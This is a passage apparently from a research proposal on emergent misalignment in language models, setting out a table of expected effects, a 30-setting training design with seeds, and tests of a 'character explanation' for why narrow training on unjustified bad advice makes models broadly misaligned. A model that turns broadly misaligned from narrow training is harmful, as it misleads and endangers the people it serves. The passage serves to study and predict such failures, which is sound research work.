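| Fuller justification | Falls | No change | No change |
| More unusual but equally innocent wording | No change | Rises | No change |
| Advice instead of code | Little change | No change | Rises |

Five levels of justification, three levels of unusualness and two formats make 30 settings, or 90 runs with three seeds per setting. All the runs should use answers of the same length and stop at the same level of narrow skill, since answer length and extra training both affected earlier results. Testing should use all 48 pre-registered questions, both in their original form and reworded to resemble the training requests. Without the reworded versions, a setting could look safe only because the questions contained no cue from the training requests.

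The character explanation would fail if misalignment stayed the same as r fell towards 1, or if innocent but unusual answers had as much effect as unjustified bad ones. Researchers could fit the relation between r and misalignment on medical advice, then predict the results for financial advice before training on it. They should also repeat the test on a second model family, because *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that the most influential examples differ between families.
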